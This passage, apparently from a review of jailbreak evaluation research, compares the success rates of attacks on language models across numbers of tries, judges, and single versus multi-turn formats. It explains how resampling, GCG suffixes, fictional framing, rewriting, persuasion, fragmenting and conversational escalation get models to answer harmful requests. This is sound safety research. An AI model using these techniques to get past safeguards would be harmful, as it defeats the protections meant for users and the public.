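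Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings did not raise ASR in themselves, and that the gain came from combining very random settings with many samples. This slightly understates the effect of the settings. Every ASR@49 in the replication used the same number of responses, and the more random settings still produced higher values, so an attacker who can resample has a reason to raise the temperature. One-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature on the smaller chat model, which has 7 billion parameters.

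### Giving GCG more responses

Such mismatches are common. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) surveyed published attacks and found that some were judged on one response per goal and others on up to 10,000. Their experiments come close to the missing comparison between GCG and plain resampling, but they use a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a different set of 100 requests.

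| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | ASR with 1 response | ASR with 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 12% | 46% |
| GCG, 250 search steps | 37% | 79% |

GCG succeeds far more often than the unmodified request at both sample sizes when each gets the same number of responses. But a tester who compared 50 responses to the unmodified request with one response to GCG would find success rates of 46% and 37%, and conclude that GCG was worse than no attack. Human labellers confirmed only a little over half of the positive verdicts they checked in this study, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gaps are wide.

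GCG's lead requires much more computation, however. According to Beyer and colleagues, one search step takes about as much computation as sampling 90 responses, so 250 steps take as much as sampling roughly 23,000. Resending the unmodified request 1,000 times reached between 61% and 71%, depending on the temperature, with a small fraction of that computation. Matching the number of target responses therefore favors GCG when attackers run the model themselves, as GCG's users typically do.

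The study also separated the effect of better prompts from that of extra tries. At each step of an attack's search, the team drew 50 responses to the current prompt and compared the result with that of the first prompt. GCG's prompts consistently improved during the search, and PAIR's did too, to a lesser extent. AutoDAN, which breeds new prompts from a population of old ones, improved on its starting prompts for only one of four models. Its handwritten starting templates were already very effective on two of the others. When such an attack beats a one-shot baseline, the search may account for little of the difference.

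Model rankings also changed with the number of responses. Under GCG with one response, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B, at 25% against 32%. With 50 responses, Gemma looked less safe, at 73% against 65%.

### A ranking that reversed on Vicuna

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) using 50 harmful requests. They then changed the budgets on Vicuna for DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, and for the rewriting attack mentioned earlier, in which the target model rephrases the request after each failure.

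| Run on Vicuna | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (1 response) | 64% (5 searches of up to 5 rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (5 responses) | 16% (1 search of up to 5 rounds) |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 percentage points in the original run but trailed it by 50 in the revised run, where each attack had at most five candidate responses per goal.

DeepInception's gain is easy to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If every goal had the same 32% chance per response, five responses would reach about 85%. The measured 66% is lower, as expected when some goals are harder than others.

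In the revised run, the rewriting attack had fewer responses and only one starting point instead of five. Each revision builds on the previous one, so a search that starts badly may never recover. The five candidates given final verdicts in the original run were the end points of five separate searches, whereas those in the revised run came from a single search. The attack also uses the target model to rephrase prompts and check for refusals, and a limit of five candidates doesn't count those calls. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the reversal to the number of responses alone.

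The restarts appear to have mattered a great deal, and may account for most of rewriting's original score. If one search succeeds on 16% of goals, five independent searches should succeed on at most about 58%. The original 64% is three goals above that, a difference that chance could easily produce with 50 goals.

Nguyen and colleagues ran no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats the goals as independent puts both gaps at more than three standard errors, so the small number of goals is unlikely to explain the reversal. They also did not repeat the complete experiment, so we don't know how much the rates would vary between runs.

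### One set of attacks, three judges

The same study shows that comparing attacks with equal attempts settles little if the judge is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is the classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows written instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark to score whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The results below are averaged over the three target models.

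| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| AutoDAN | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| No attack | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation came first under two judges and last under the third. The researchers found the reason when they read the responses. For 31 of the 50 goals on Vicuna, the selected response only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help the attacker.

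No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted successes on more than a third of the goals. Keyword matching is usually the most lenient judge, but it can also be too strict. For persuasion on Vicuna, it counted successes on 92% of the 50 goals, while Qwen3-30B counted successes on all of them. On the four goals where they differed, every response contained a listed refusal phrase, but Qwen3-30B rated at least one response per goal as a useful answer.

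Qwen3-30B's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated it for this task, and they had also used it to write the persuasion prompts and guide PAIR's search. That overlap may partly explain why persuasion ranks first under this judge. The attacks' budgets in these runs also ranged from one candidate response to five, so none of the three columns ranks the attacks fairly.

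### Repeating the unmodified request

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured a resampling baseline for Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Chu and colleagues had given the attacks about 50 tries per goal but the unmodified request only one. On Llama 2 7B, that single try succeeded on 31% of goals. The best attack reached 88%, with an uncertainty of about four points, and many others were below 60%.

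Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, without any attack, and measured a success rate of 83%. Taken at face value, this means that most of the best attack's advantage over a single request came from having more tries, and that many of the other attacks did worse than repeating the request.

The 83% calls for caution because many of the 160 requests are not clearly harmful. These include most of the political ones discussed earlier and one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. When a model readily answers much of the test set, every attack scores close to the maximum, and real differences between attacks become hard to see.

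The two studies also used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected their judge, the classifier from Huang and colleagues, to agree with Chu's on most responses, but Nguyen and colleagues' results give some reason to distrust that classifier on repeated samples. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. None of their three judges had counted a success when they sent each request only once.

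| How successes were counted | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

The classifier's rate was nearly twice that of the manual review. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The manual figure is also uncertain because it rests on one author's subjective judgement, although that author largely agreed with Qwen3-30B on the cases it had passed. The two studies used different requests and settings, so the 83% can't be scaled down by the same proportion, but it looks more like an upper estimate of the rate of useful harmful answers than a measurement of it.

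Temperature is another reason for doubt. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Chouldechova and colleagues got the 83% figure at 2.0, a setting at which models often produce nonsense. Beyer and colleagues resampled unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B at a range of temperatures, using a judge that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing. ASR@1,000 peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it as the responses became incoherent. Llama 2 may behave differently, but a resampling baseline that is highest at 2.0 needs a judge that can recognise gibberish.

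A reader often can't correct for any of this afterwards. Monteuuis and colleagues write that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature.

A smaller question is how many separate draws each goal received in Nguyen and colleagues' 100 repeats. They list a seed of 0 and say that the settings were otherwise the same as in the main benchmark. If the software had reused that seed on every call, the hundred responses would have been almost identical, and the jump from 0% to 100% under keyword matching shows that they weren't. Counting the distinct responses for each goal would answer the question.

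Even with these discounts, the main finding stands. On the most sceptical count, the model gave a harmful answer for about 21 of the 50 goals within 100 tries at an ordinary temperature, though it had passed every one-shot test. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing them, but the experiment measures outputs and reveals little about what the model has retained.

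How much resampling achieves varies greatly between models. Beyer and colleagues measured it on four, at a temperature of 1.

| Model | 1 response | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The last model had extra training to return to refusing after it has begun to comply. Against either defence, a thousand tries achieved about as much as a single try against Llama 3.1 8B. An attack that reached 50% success on one of these two defended models within 100 tries would clearly have done something that resampling can't.

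### Results on stronger models

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and the models in Beyer and colleagues' study have at most 8 billion parameters. On the leading commercial models of 2024, plain resampling was already much less effective than randomly changing the prompt. In Hughes and colleagues' 500-attempt comparison, random changes succeeded on 56% of goals with GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for unmodified requests, which implies a baseline of about 2.5%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 68%, 3.5 times a baseline of about 19%. The manual checks make incoherent text less of a concern here. Luo and Han's 9% for Claude Sonnet 4 after 80 tries fits this pattern.

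*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest re-run with equal counts. It tested 11 published attacks under the same limits on the number of target responses. The table shows average results for five of these attacks across 100 goals and five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. ReNeLLM uses a second language model to rewrite the request and place it inside an innocent-looking task. TAP searches a tree of candidate prompts, and Rainbow Teaming builds a varied archive of them.

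| Attack | 1 response | 5 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40% | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| TAP | 16% | 36% | 60% | 72% |
| Random character changes | 9% | 27% | 60% | 79% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2% | 24% | 55% | 77% |
| PAIR | 1% | 30% | 43% | 54% |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, so its advantage in this test doesn't depend on the number of tries, but the order of the other attacks does. TAP was well ahead of random character changes at five responses, level with them at 30 and behind at 100. PAIR rose from last of eight attacks at one response to third at five, then fell to sixth at 100. PAIR beat random changes at five responses and lost to them at 100, so two papers using different budgets could truthfully report opposite results.

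To estimate how much these patterns depended on the particular goals, He and colleagues resampled the goals 2,000 times for two of the models, using a second test set. The curves kept their overall shapes, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets, so small differences in the table mean little. Because the procedure reused existing responses and verdicts, it doesn't measure variation between complete runs or errors by the judge.

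Allowing each attack the same number of target responses also did not equalize calls to the model that writes its prompts. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target response per goal but an average of about 17 calls to its prompt-writing model. PAIR needed up to 13 target responses and about seven such calls. ReNeLLM's lead holds for an attacker who worries about detection by the target's provider, but an attacker who pays for every call to a prompt-writing model might choose another attack.

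He and colleagues also tested some of the attacks on three commercial models from 2025 and early 2026, with 20 target responses per goal and a stricter judge.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random character changes | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35% |

Random changes, which had been competitive on the older models, did far worse than the other attacks. TAP and ReNeLLM tied on average but differed widely on each model, so neither can be called stronger in general, even with equal attempts.

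These tests ran at temperature zero, where resending an unmodified request achieves little, so they include no true resampling baseline. Random changes to the request are the nearest substitute, and in Hughes and colleagues' experiments they worked much better than resending the original. If random changes reach only 7% in 20 tries, extra tries alone are unlikely to explain the 35% that TAP and ReNeLLM reached in the same number. On these models, the design of the attack accounts for most of the difference.

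## Conversational attacks tested with turns and retries held fixed

Many researchers regard conversations as a stronger class of attack than single messages, partly because early turns build up context. *Not All Turns Matter* argues that spreading a request over several turns, so that no single message looks harmful, also makes the attack harder to detect. Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, suggest that long exchanges wear down a model's defences.

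These mechanisms are plausible, but the best-known evidence for them compares attacks that had different numbers of tries, or prompts that went through different amounts of selection.

### Three comparisons behind the claim

In 2024, Li and colleagues had people attack defended models in conversation. According to *M2S* (2025), a study of converting such conversations into single prompts, these attacks succeeded on over 70% of goals from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks had reached only single-digit success rates against strong defences.

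People wrote the multi-turn attacks and software wrote the single-turn ones, so the two sets differed in more than the number of turns. A person can think about each refusal before answering it. The 537 conversations in Li and colleagues' dataset also run from 2 to 34 turns, so some drew dozens of replies from the model. The result is good evidence that defences that stop automated single messages can fail against persistent people, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the conversational format, the human attackers or the extra replies.

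Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, later sent the multi-turn conversations from this dataset to newer models as fixed scripts. Repetition helped these conversational attacks too. On Llama 3.1 8B, 49% succeeded in a single run and 78% succeeded at least once in ten runs, according to the automated judge Llama Guard.

AutoAdv, built by Reddy and colleagues, uses a second language model to disguise a harmful request. If the target model refuses, the second model reads the refusal and writes a follow-up in the same conversation, stopping at the first success or when it runs out of turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 86% of goals within five turns, compared with 35% when it had only one. Each turn produced another scored reply, so the five-turn version had up to five chances to succeed on each goal.

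Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed on 1 - 0.65^5 of goals, or about 88%. That is slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. The 88% is an upper bound, because the rate falls if some goals are harder than others, down to 35% if each goal either always or never succeeds. Retries alone could have produced any rate from 35% to 88%, so we can't tell how much of AutoAdv's gain came from conversation.

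Still, 86% is very close to the maximum, and two of the single-prompt attacks discussed earlier fell further short of theirs. With five responses, ReNeLLM reached 84% in He and colleagues' comparison, against a maximum of 92%, and DeepInception reached 66% on Vicuna, against a maximum of 85%.

AutoAdv's first message succeeded on 35% of goals, and each of its four later turns succeeded, on average, on about 32% of the goals still unbroken, even though the easiest goals had already been broken. By the same measure, success fell from 40% on the first try to 28% on later tries for ReNeLLM, and from 32% to 16% for DeepInception. These studies used different targets, goals and judges, so the comparison is only weak evidence that AutoAdv's follow-ups did better than repetition alone.

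Even then, the advantage may not come from the conversation. AutoAdv's attacker learns from each refusal, and it could still do so if it sent each new message in a fresh conversation. Testing a version with five such messages would have separated the effect of the attacker's learning from the effect of the target seeing earlier turns.

MultiBreak, a dataset by Song and colleagues, contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. The team compared these conversations with single prompts that ADV-LLM, the suffix-writing model, produced for the same requests, scoring both by ASR@1. The conversations succeeded more often, by a margin that grew with the number of turns.

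However, the conversations had been selected for success, and Song and colleagues describe no comparable filter for the single prompts. They used fine-tuned models to write conversations of three different lengths for each request. They tried these on four open-weight models and kept a conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. Another model rewrote conversations that had mixed results, and the rewritten versions were tested again. Requests that still had no successful conversation went into the next round, with a generator trained on the successes so far.

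This kind of selection can create a gap by itself. Suppose a tenth of all drafts succeed on 80% of models and the rest never succeed. The success rate across all drafts is 8%, but a dataset containing only the successful drafts has a rate of 80%. The ASR@1 for that dataset counts one attempt per conversation and leaves out the search that found the successful drafts.

The breakdown by type of request has a related problem. Song and colleagues picked the five categories in which single prompts had done worst and found that six-turn conversations raised success by up to 45 points. Categories chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when retested, so part of that gain would probably have appeared if the team had just run new single prompts.

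An appendix to the paper comes closer to an unselected comparison. The team had its trained generators write conversations for 50 new requests.

| Target | Original request, 1 turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 15% | 17% |

Conversations now have an advantage of only 3 to 13 percentage points, and it doesn't grow consistently with conversation length. Even this comparison favors conversations, because the single message was the original request, undisguised. The differences are also imprecise, since a rate of 8% on 50 requests is only four successes.

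### Five conversational attacks under one limit

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, MT-JailBench, to find out how much published rankings of conversational attacks depend on test conditions. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the messages for every attack, so none benefited from a more capable model.

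The attacks differ widely in how they respond to failure. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, rewrites a refused message and continues. Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) also revises the current turn, often by adding an intermediate step. Chain of Attack (CoA) can go back to earlier turns repeatedly. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming can abandon a conversation and start again with a new plan.

In the first setting, each attack had a budget modelled on its original paper, with up to five turns per conversation and 50 interactions per goal. This let X-Teaming try ten plans and ActorBreaker five, while Crescendo could retry each turn ten times. In the second setting, every attack had at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, and none could restart, so X-Teaming and ActorBreaker could try only one plan each.

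Zhang and colleagues also scored the results twice, once with the judge that came with each attack and once counting a success only if three different judges agreed. Crescendo used the same judge as ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. The results for GPT-5 show both effects.

| Attack on GPT-5 | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
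|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| FITD | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Crescendo rises from last under the original conditions to second under the strictest ones, while CoA falls from first to third and FITD from second to last. On the other three models, Crescendo ranks first under the strictest conditions, with 67% on GPT-4o, 64% on the larger Llama and 46% on the smaller one. X-Teaming is second on all three.

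The common limit hurt some attacks much more than others. Averaged over the four models, with each attack scored by its own judge, ActorBreaker lost 29 points, X-Teaming 23, CoA 20 and FITD 4, while Crescendo gained 1. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did 5 points better with the smaller budget. Most of that gain is probably random variation, which gives a rough idea of how much these rates can vary between runs.

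### What the three judges changed

Requiring three judges to agree changed the results even more for two of the attacks. With the original budgets, FITD lost an average of 66 points and CoA 50, while ActorBreaker lost 19, X-Teaming 16 and Crescendo 8.

FITD and CoA each came with a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. The other three attacks used a five-point scale, which was stricter. The FITD and CoA judges were about equally lenient on most attacks, but FITD's own success rate was less than half as high under CoA's judge as under FITD's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to it and inflate that attack's score.

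Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them are sets of instructions for the same model, GPT-4o, and may share its mistakes.

The final ranking may also be unfair to attacks with lenient judges. Each attack stops when its own judge reports success, so a lenient judge can end an attack on a poor answer when the remaining interactions might have produced a better one. FITD and CoA then fail the stricter test with part of their budgets unused. Using the same strict judge inside every attack would be fairer.

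A further experiment partly answers this objection. Zhang and colleagues replaced one component of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent from another attack. They tested each version on GPT-4o with the same judge and up to 20 interactions. Success fell substantially whenever they replaced Crescendo's method of writing prompts, while changing how the attack repaired messages or allocated its tries had smaller effects. Crescendo's good result therefore seems to come partly from the quality of its messages.

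Differences between attacks can remain large when budgets are equal. In a test of 21 models with the same limit of 20 interactions and a single judge, Crescendo succeeded on 31% of goals with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3% for X-Teaming. On GPT-5, X-Teaming did better, succeeding on 33% of goals compared with 25% for Crescendo. A hybrid of the two beat both on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

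The exact order on GPT-5 in the main comparison is less certain. Under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming led Crescendo by 11 goals out of 159, and Crescendo led CoA by the same margin. Each gap is roughly calculated to be less than two standard errors, so another run could reorder the top three. CoA's fall from 81% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Repeating one strategy

X-Teaming generates different plans, each with its own persona and setting. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this variety helps more than repeating one fixed strategy. Both sides used X-Teaming's rules for repairs and retries. One side received a new plan for every run, while the other used Crescendo's fixed strategy each time, with a high temperature so that the messages varied. Each side had up to 15 runs, and goals dropped out once an attack on them succeeded.

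The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, so a tester who stopped after three would have thought it clearly better. The planned strategies improved more slowly but reached about the same success rate by the end of all 15 runs.

The team also measured how similar in meaning the attack messages were across runs, with higher scores indicating greater similarity. Against GPT-4o, the opening messages scored 0.81 for the fixed strategy and 0.77 for the planned ones, so the plans added some variety at the start. Averaged over all turns, the scores were 0.82 and 0.81. The planned conversations became more alike after the opening, perhaps because every conversation was heading for the same request.

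This experiment is a conversational counterpart to the resampling baseline that Nguyen and colleagues measured for single requests. An attack that uses ten strategies should outperform ten runs of one strategy before researchers attribute its success to variety.

### What the common limit leaves open

The limited setting changes the total number of interactions, the retries per turn and the number of plans at once, and no run removed restarts without changing the other limits. Some of the losses in Zhang and colleagues' comparison still suggest that restarts are the most useful part of the larger budget. X-Teaming had three retries per turn in both settings, so its 23-point loss must come from having one plan instead of ten and fewer interactions overall. Crescendo's retries fell from ten to three, with almost no effect.

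The same number of interactions may not mean the same number of target responses either. At each turn, CoA asks the target for an extra reply without the conversation history, to measure how much the context has helped. FITD can test its opening message on the target before the main conversation. If the limit of 10 doesn't cover these calls, both attacks drew more replies than the others. The extra replies gave them information rather than more chances at the final verdict, and neither attack ranked near the top.

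The study also didn't include a single-message attack, so it ranks conversational attacks under a common budget but can't show whether conversation itself helps. An attacker sending ten separate messages might have done as well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against plotting success rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and conversations on one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

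### Single messages and conversations with similar budgets

The closest available comparison is in *Not All Turns Matter*, which gave single-message attacks roughly as many calls to the target as conversations of up to five turns. The table shows its results averaged over three sets of goals.

| Attack | Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | single messages | 71% | 47% | 4% |
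| Jailbreak-R1 | single messages | 43% | 31% | 3% |
| PAIR | single messages | 30% | 26% | 4% |
| Crescendo | conversation | 56% | 22% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | conversation | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| MUSE-A | conversation | 44% | 16% | 5% |
| ActorAttack | conversation | 37% | 37% | 35% |

Whether single-message or conversational attacks worked better depended on the model. On the Qwen and Llama models, the best attack used single messages. On gpt-oss-20b, all three single-message attacks failed almost completely, while two of the conversational attacks succeeded on about a third of goals.

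The conversational attacks used GPT-4o to plan or write their messages, while PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. This makes AutoDAN-Turbo's lead on two targets more impressive and the conversational attacks' lead on gpt-oss-20b less so. The number of target calls was also matched only approximately, and some attacks made many more than others.

Another result in the same paper helps with the first problem. Before training a 3-billion-parameter model to attack, the researchers tested it as a conversational attacker. It succeeded on 43% of goals against Qwen, 23% against Llama and 21% against gpt-oss-20b. PAIR is a natural comparison because it also had five queries and revised its prompt after each reply. However, PAIR's target never saw the earlier exchanges, and PAIR's attacker model was more than twice as large.

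PAIR did slightly better on Llama, at 26%. On gpt-oss-20b, the smaller attacker reached 21% and PAIR only 4%. That difference is hard to explain by the number of tries or by a more capable attacker. The two attackers had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the visible history. Still, it is some of the best evidence that conversation helps against at least one model.

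In the same study, attackers trained for conversation had much higher success rates. The 3-billion-parameter model scored between 21% and 43% on the three targets before training and between 81% and 91% after it, in the same format, so the higher rates mostly show the effect of training. The paper's training settings, 130 steps of 32 conversations, amount to 4,160 conversations and up to 20,800 target responses, none of which count toward the test budget of five. An equally thorough comparison would train a single-message attacker against the same targets.

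*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) makes a similar comparison using a small model trained to talk a larger AI assistant into a prohibited action, such as sending private data by email. Software checked whether the assistant had carried out the action, so the result didn't depend on anyone's judgement of a reply. One version of the attacker could use up to three turns, and the other could send only one message but had a larger token budget.

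The single-message version peaked at 73.1% success during training, and the conversational version peaked at 77.4%. This four-point difference may mean nothing, since it compares the highest points of two noisy training curves. The comparison also adjusted tokens rather than target responses, which allowed the conversational version up to three replies to the other's one, yet it still gained little. Nellessen and Kachman found that their trained attackers tended to settle on short messages resembling instructions rather than gradual persuasion.

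*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested attacks with the same content in two formats, as single prompts and as conversations. Averaged over the models tested, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% as conversations.

The difference is small on average but larger for individual models. Of the attacks that worked in at least one format on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, none worked only as a conversation, and a third worked only as a single prompt. Testing with single prompts alone would therefore have found all the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 but missed many of those on Opus.

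The counts behind these percentages may be small. The two figures for Opus are five twelfths and one twelfth. If those are five attacks and one attack out of 12, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Replies to the same attack also vary, so some attacks will appear to work in only one format even if the format makes no difference.

*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) tested an attack that depended more clearly on its turns. The attack breaks a request into fragments and sends them in separate messages. It succeeded less often when the researchers sent all the fragments at once. Adding typical model replies between the fragments, still within one message, recovered some of the loss. This suggests that part of the benefit of separate messages came from the earlier replies in the context rather than from having more chances. The single-message version still worked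 fairly often on GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

### How much of the conversation does the work

An attack that allows several turns can still succeed mostly on the first. *PsychJail* (2026) trained a persuasive attacker for conversations of up to five turns and tested it on 543 prompts against each of four targets. The mean turn at which attacks succeeded was between 1.20 and 1.37. A mean of 1.37 implies that at least 63% of successes came with the first message, before any context had built up.

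The training in *PsychJail* rewarded early success, so an attacker trained differently might use more turns. But a table would list *PsychJail*'s score under "multi-turn attacks", and a reader could easily take it as evidence that conversation makes attacks more effective. Publishing the success rate after each turn would prevent this.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, report separate curves for the number of turns allowed and the number of conversations sampled. Their main measure, ASR5@3, allows three conversations of five turns, or up to 15 target responses per goal. Their best attacker reached 98% on this measure.

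When an attack succeeds late in a conversation, researchers can test whether the earlier turns were necessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful conversations from X-Teaming and from TROJail, a trained attacker. They removed messages from the beginning, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. They looked for the shortest run of final messages that matched the original result.

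For two-turn conversations, the shortest sufficient ending averaged 73% of the original length with X-Teaming and 68% with TROJail. That ending must be either one message or two, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. Each of those attacks was effectively a single prompt that the attacker had used a conversation to find. Among 111 successful five-turn conversations, the shortest sufficient ending averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages.

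These results suggest that much of the earlier conversation is unnecessary once the attacker has found the right messages, but that in the longer successes the last message alone often isn't enough. The method probably underestimates how much context matters, because it tries endings of several lengths and takes the shortest that works. Each extra replay is another chance for a short ending to succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues also point out that the removed turns may have been needed to discover the later ones.

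*Not All Turns Matter* tested successful conversations by removing one earlier exchange at a time, keeping the final message fixed and generating a new final reply. The attack failed in 47% of cases. The paper treats this as an approximate measure, since removing an exchange can leave the conversation incoherent. A borderline success might also fail when the reply is regenerated with nothing removed, but this should be uncommon because the target's temperature was zero. Even so, a failure rate this high is hard to reconcile with the idea that turns are merely extra tries.

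The same paper tested whether individual messages look harmless by using a classifier to label the attacker's messages in successful conversations as safe, controversial or unsafe. With gpt-oss-20b as the target, the classifier labeled 87% of opening messages safe, but by the fifth turn it labeled only 20% safe and 46% unsafe. With Qwen2.5-7B, it labeled 80% of fifth messages unsafe. The harmful request eventually became visible in most of these conversations, so a filter that checked each message separately could have caught many of them at the end.

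The harmless openings may matter more for some models than for others. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. That fits the earlier comparison, in which single-message attacks almost never succeeded on gpt-oss-20b.

Keeping the full conversation history can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns. One group continued the same conversation, and another returned to the most promising point, keeping only the messages needed to reproduce it. For X-Teaming, averaged over six target models, success rose by 8.8 percentage points with the full history and by 17.4 with the shorter one. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, success rose from 14% to 22% with the full history and to 34% with the shorter one.

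A third group returned to the same promising point but kept everything that had led up to it. This group gained 10.5 points on average, so dropping the failed turns at the end accounts for only a small part of the improvement. However, the budgets were not quite equal. Finding the shorter history requires replays, which for a five-turn conversation can take up to 15 target responses on top of the five extra turns. Some of the gain from the shorter history may come from those additional responses.

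## Rewriting a conversation as a single prompt

Wei and colleagues shortened successful conversations by dropping the early messages and sending the rest unchanged. Another test puts everything the attacker wrote into one message, so the model reads the same requests without having replied in between. If the merged message works as often as the conversation did, the attack could have been delivered without the back-and-forth.

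Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, ran this test on 537 conversations in which people had got AI models to answer harmful requests. They merged the user's turns from each conversation into one structured message. On four models, they report ASRs of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points above the original conversations, with less than half the tokens. However, the merged messages had more tries, so the higher ASRs don't by themselves show that one message works better than a conversation.

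### The best of three formats

Ha and colleagues wrote each merged message in three formats. For the headline figures, they took the highest-scoring of the three replies for each conversation.

| Target | Original conversation | Weakest format | Strongest format | Best of three per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
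| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% | 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 95.9% |

The range of 70.6% to 95.9% and the 17.5-point gain both come from the last column, which is ASR@3, whereas each conversation ran only once. Six of the 12 results for a single format are above the conversation's score, and the other six are below it. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that they highlight the best case, which assumes an attacker who can pick the right format every time.

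They repeated the experiment on two other collections of conversations, CoSafe and ATTACK_600. Averaging over the four models shows how much of the gain depends on having three tries.

| Conversations | Average gain with one format | Average gain with the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 537 human attacks | 1.8 points | 11.0 points |
| 300 from CoSafe | 2.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 600 from ATTACK_600 | 5.9 points | 25.5 points |

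The small gains in the middle column come largely from Mistral 7B, where every format beat the conversation on all three collections. On the other three models, individual formats did better than the conversation in 13 comparisons, worse in 12, and tied in two. Overall, one merged message works about as well as one replay of the conversation.

A fairer test of the best of three would also run each conversation three times. The extra runs could matter a lot, because repetition greatly raised success when Song and colleagues replayed the same human attacks.

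The extra tries reverse two of the paper's other results. Ha and colleagues use a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1. They count 0.25 or more as a success, and also report the share of replies with a perfect score. On that stricter measure, the conversation beat the merged message in 10 of the 12 single-format comparisons, by about five percentage points on average, possibly because a reply covering several requests at once gives less detail on each. But the best of three tries beat the conversation on all four models.

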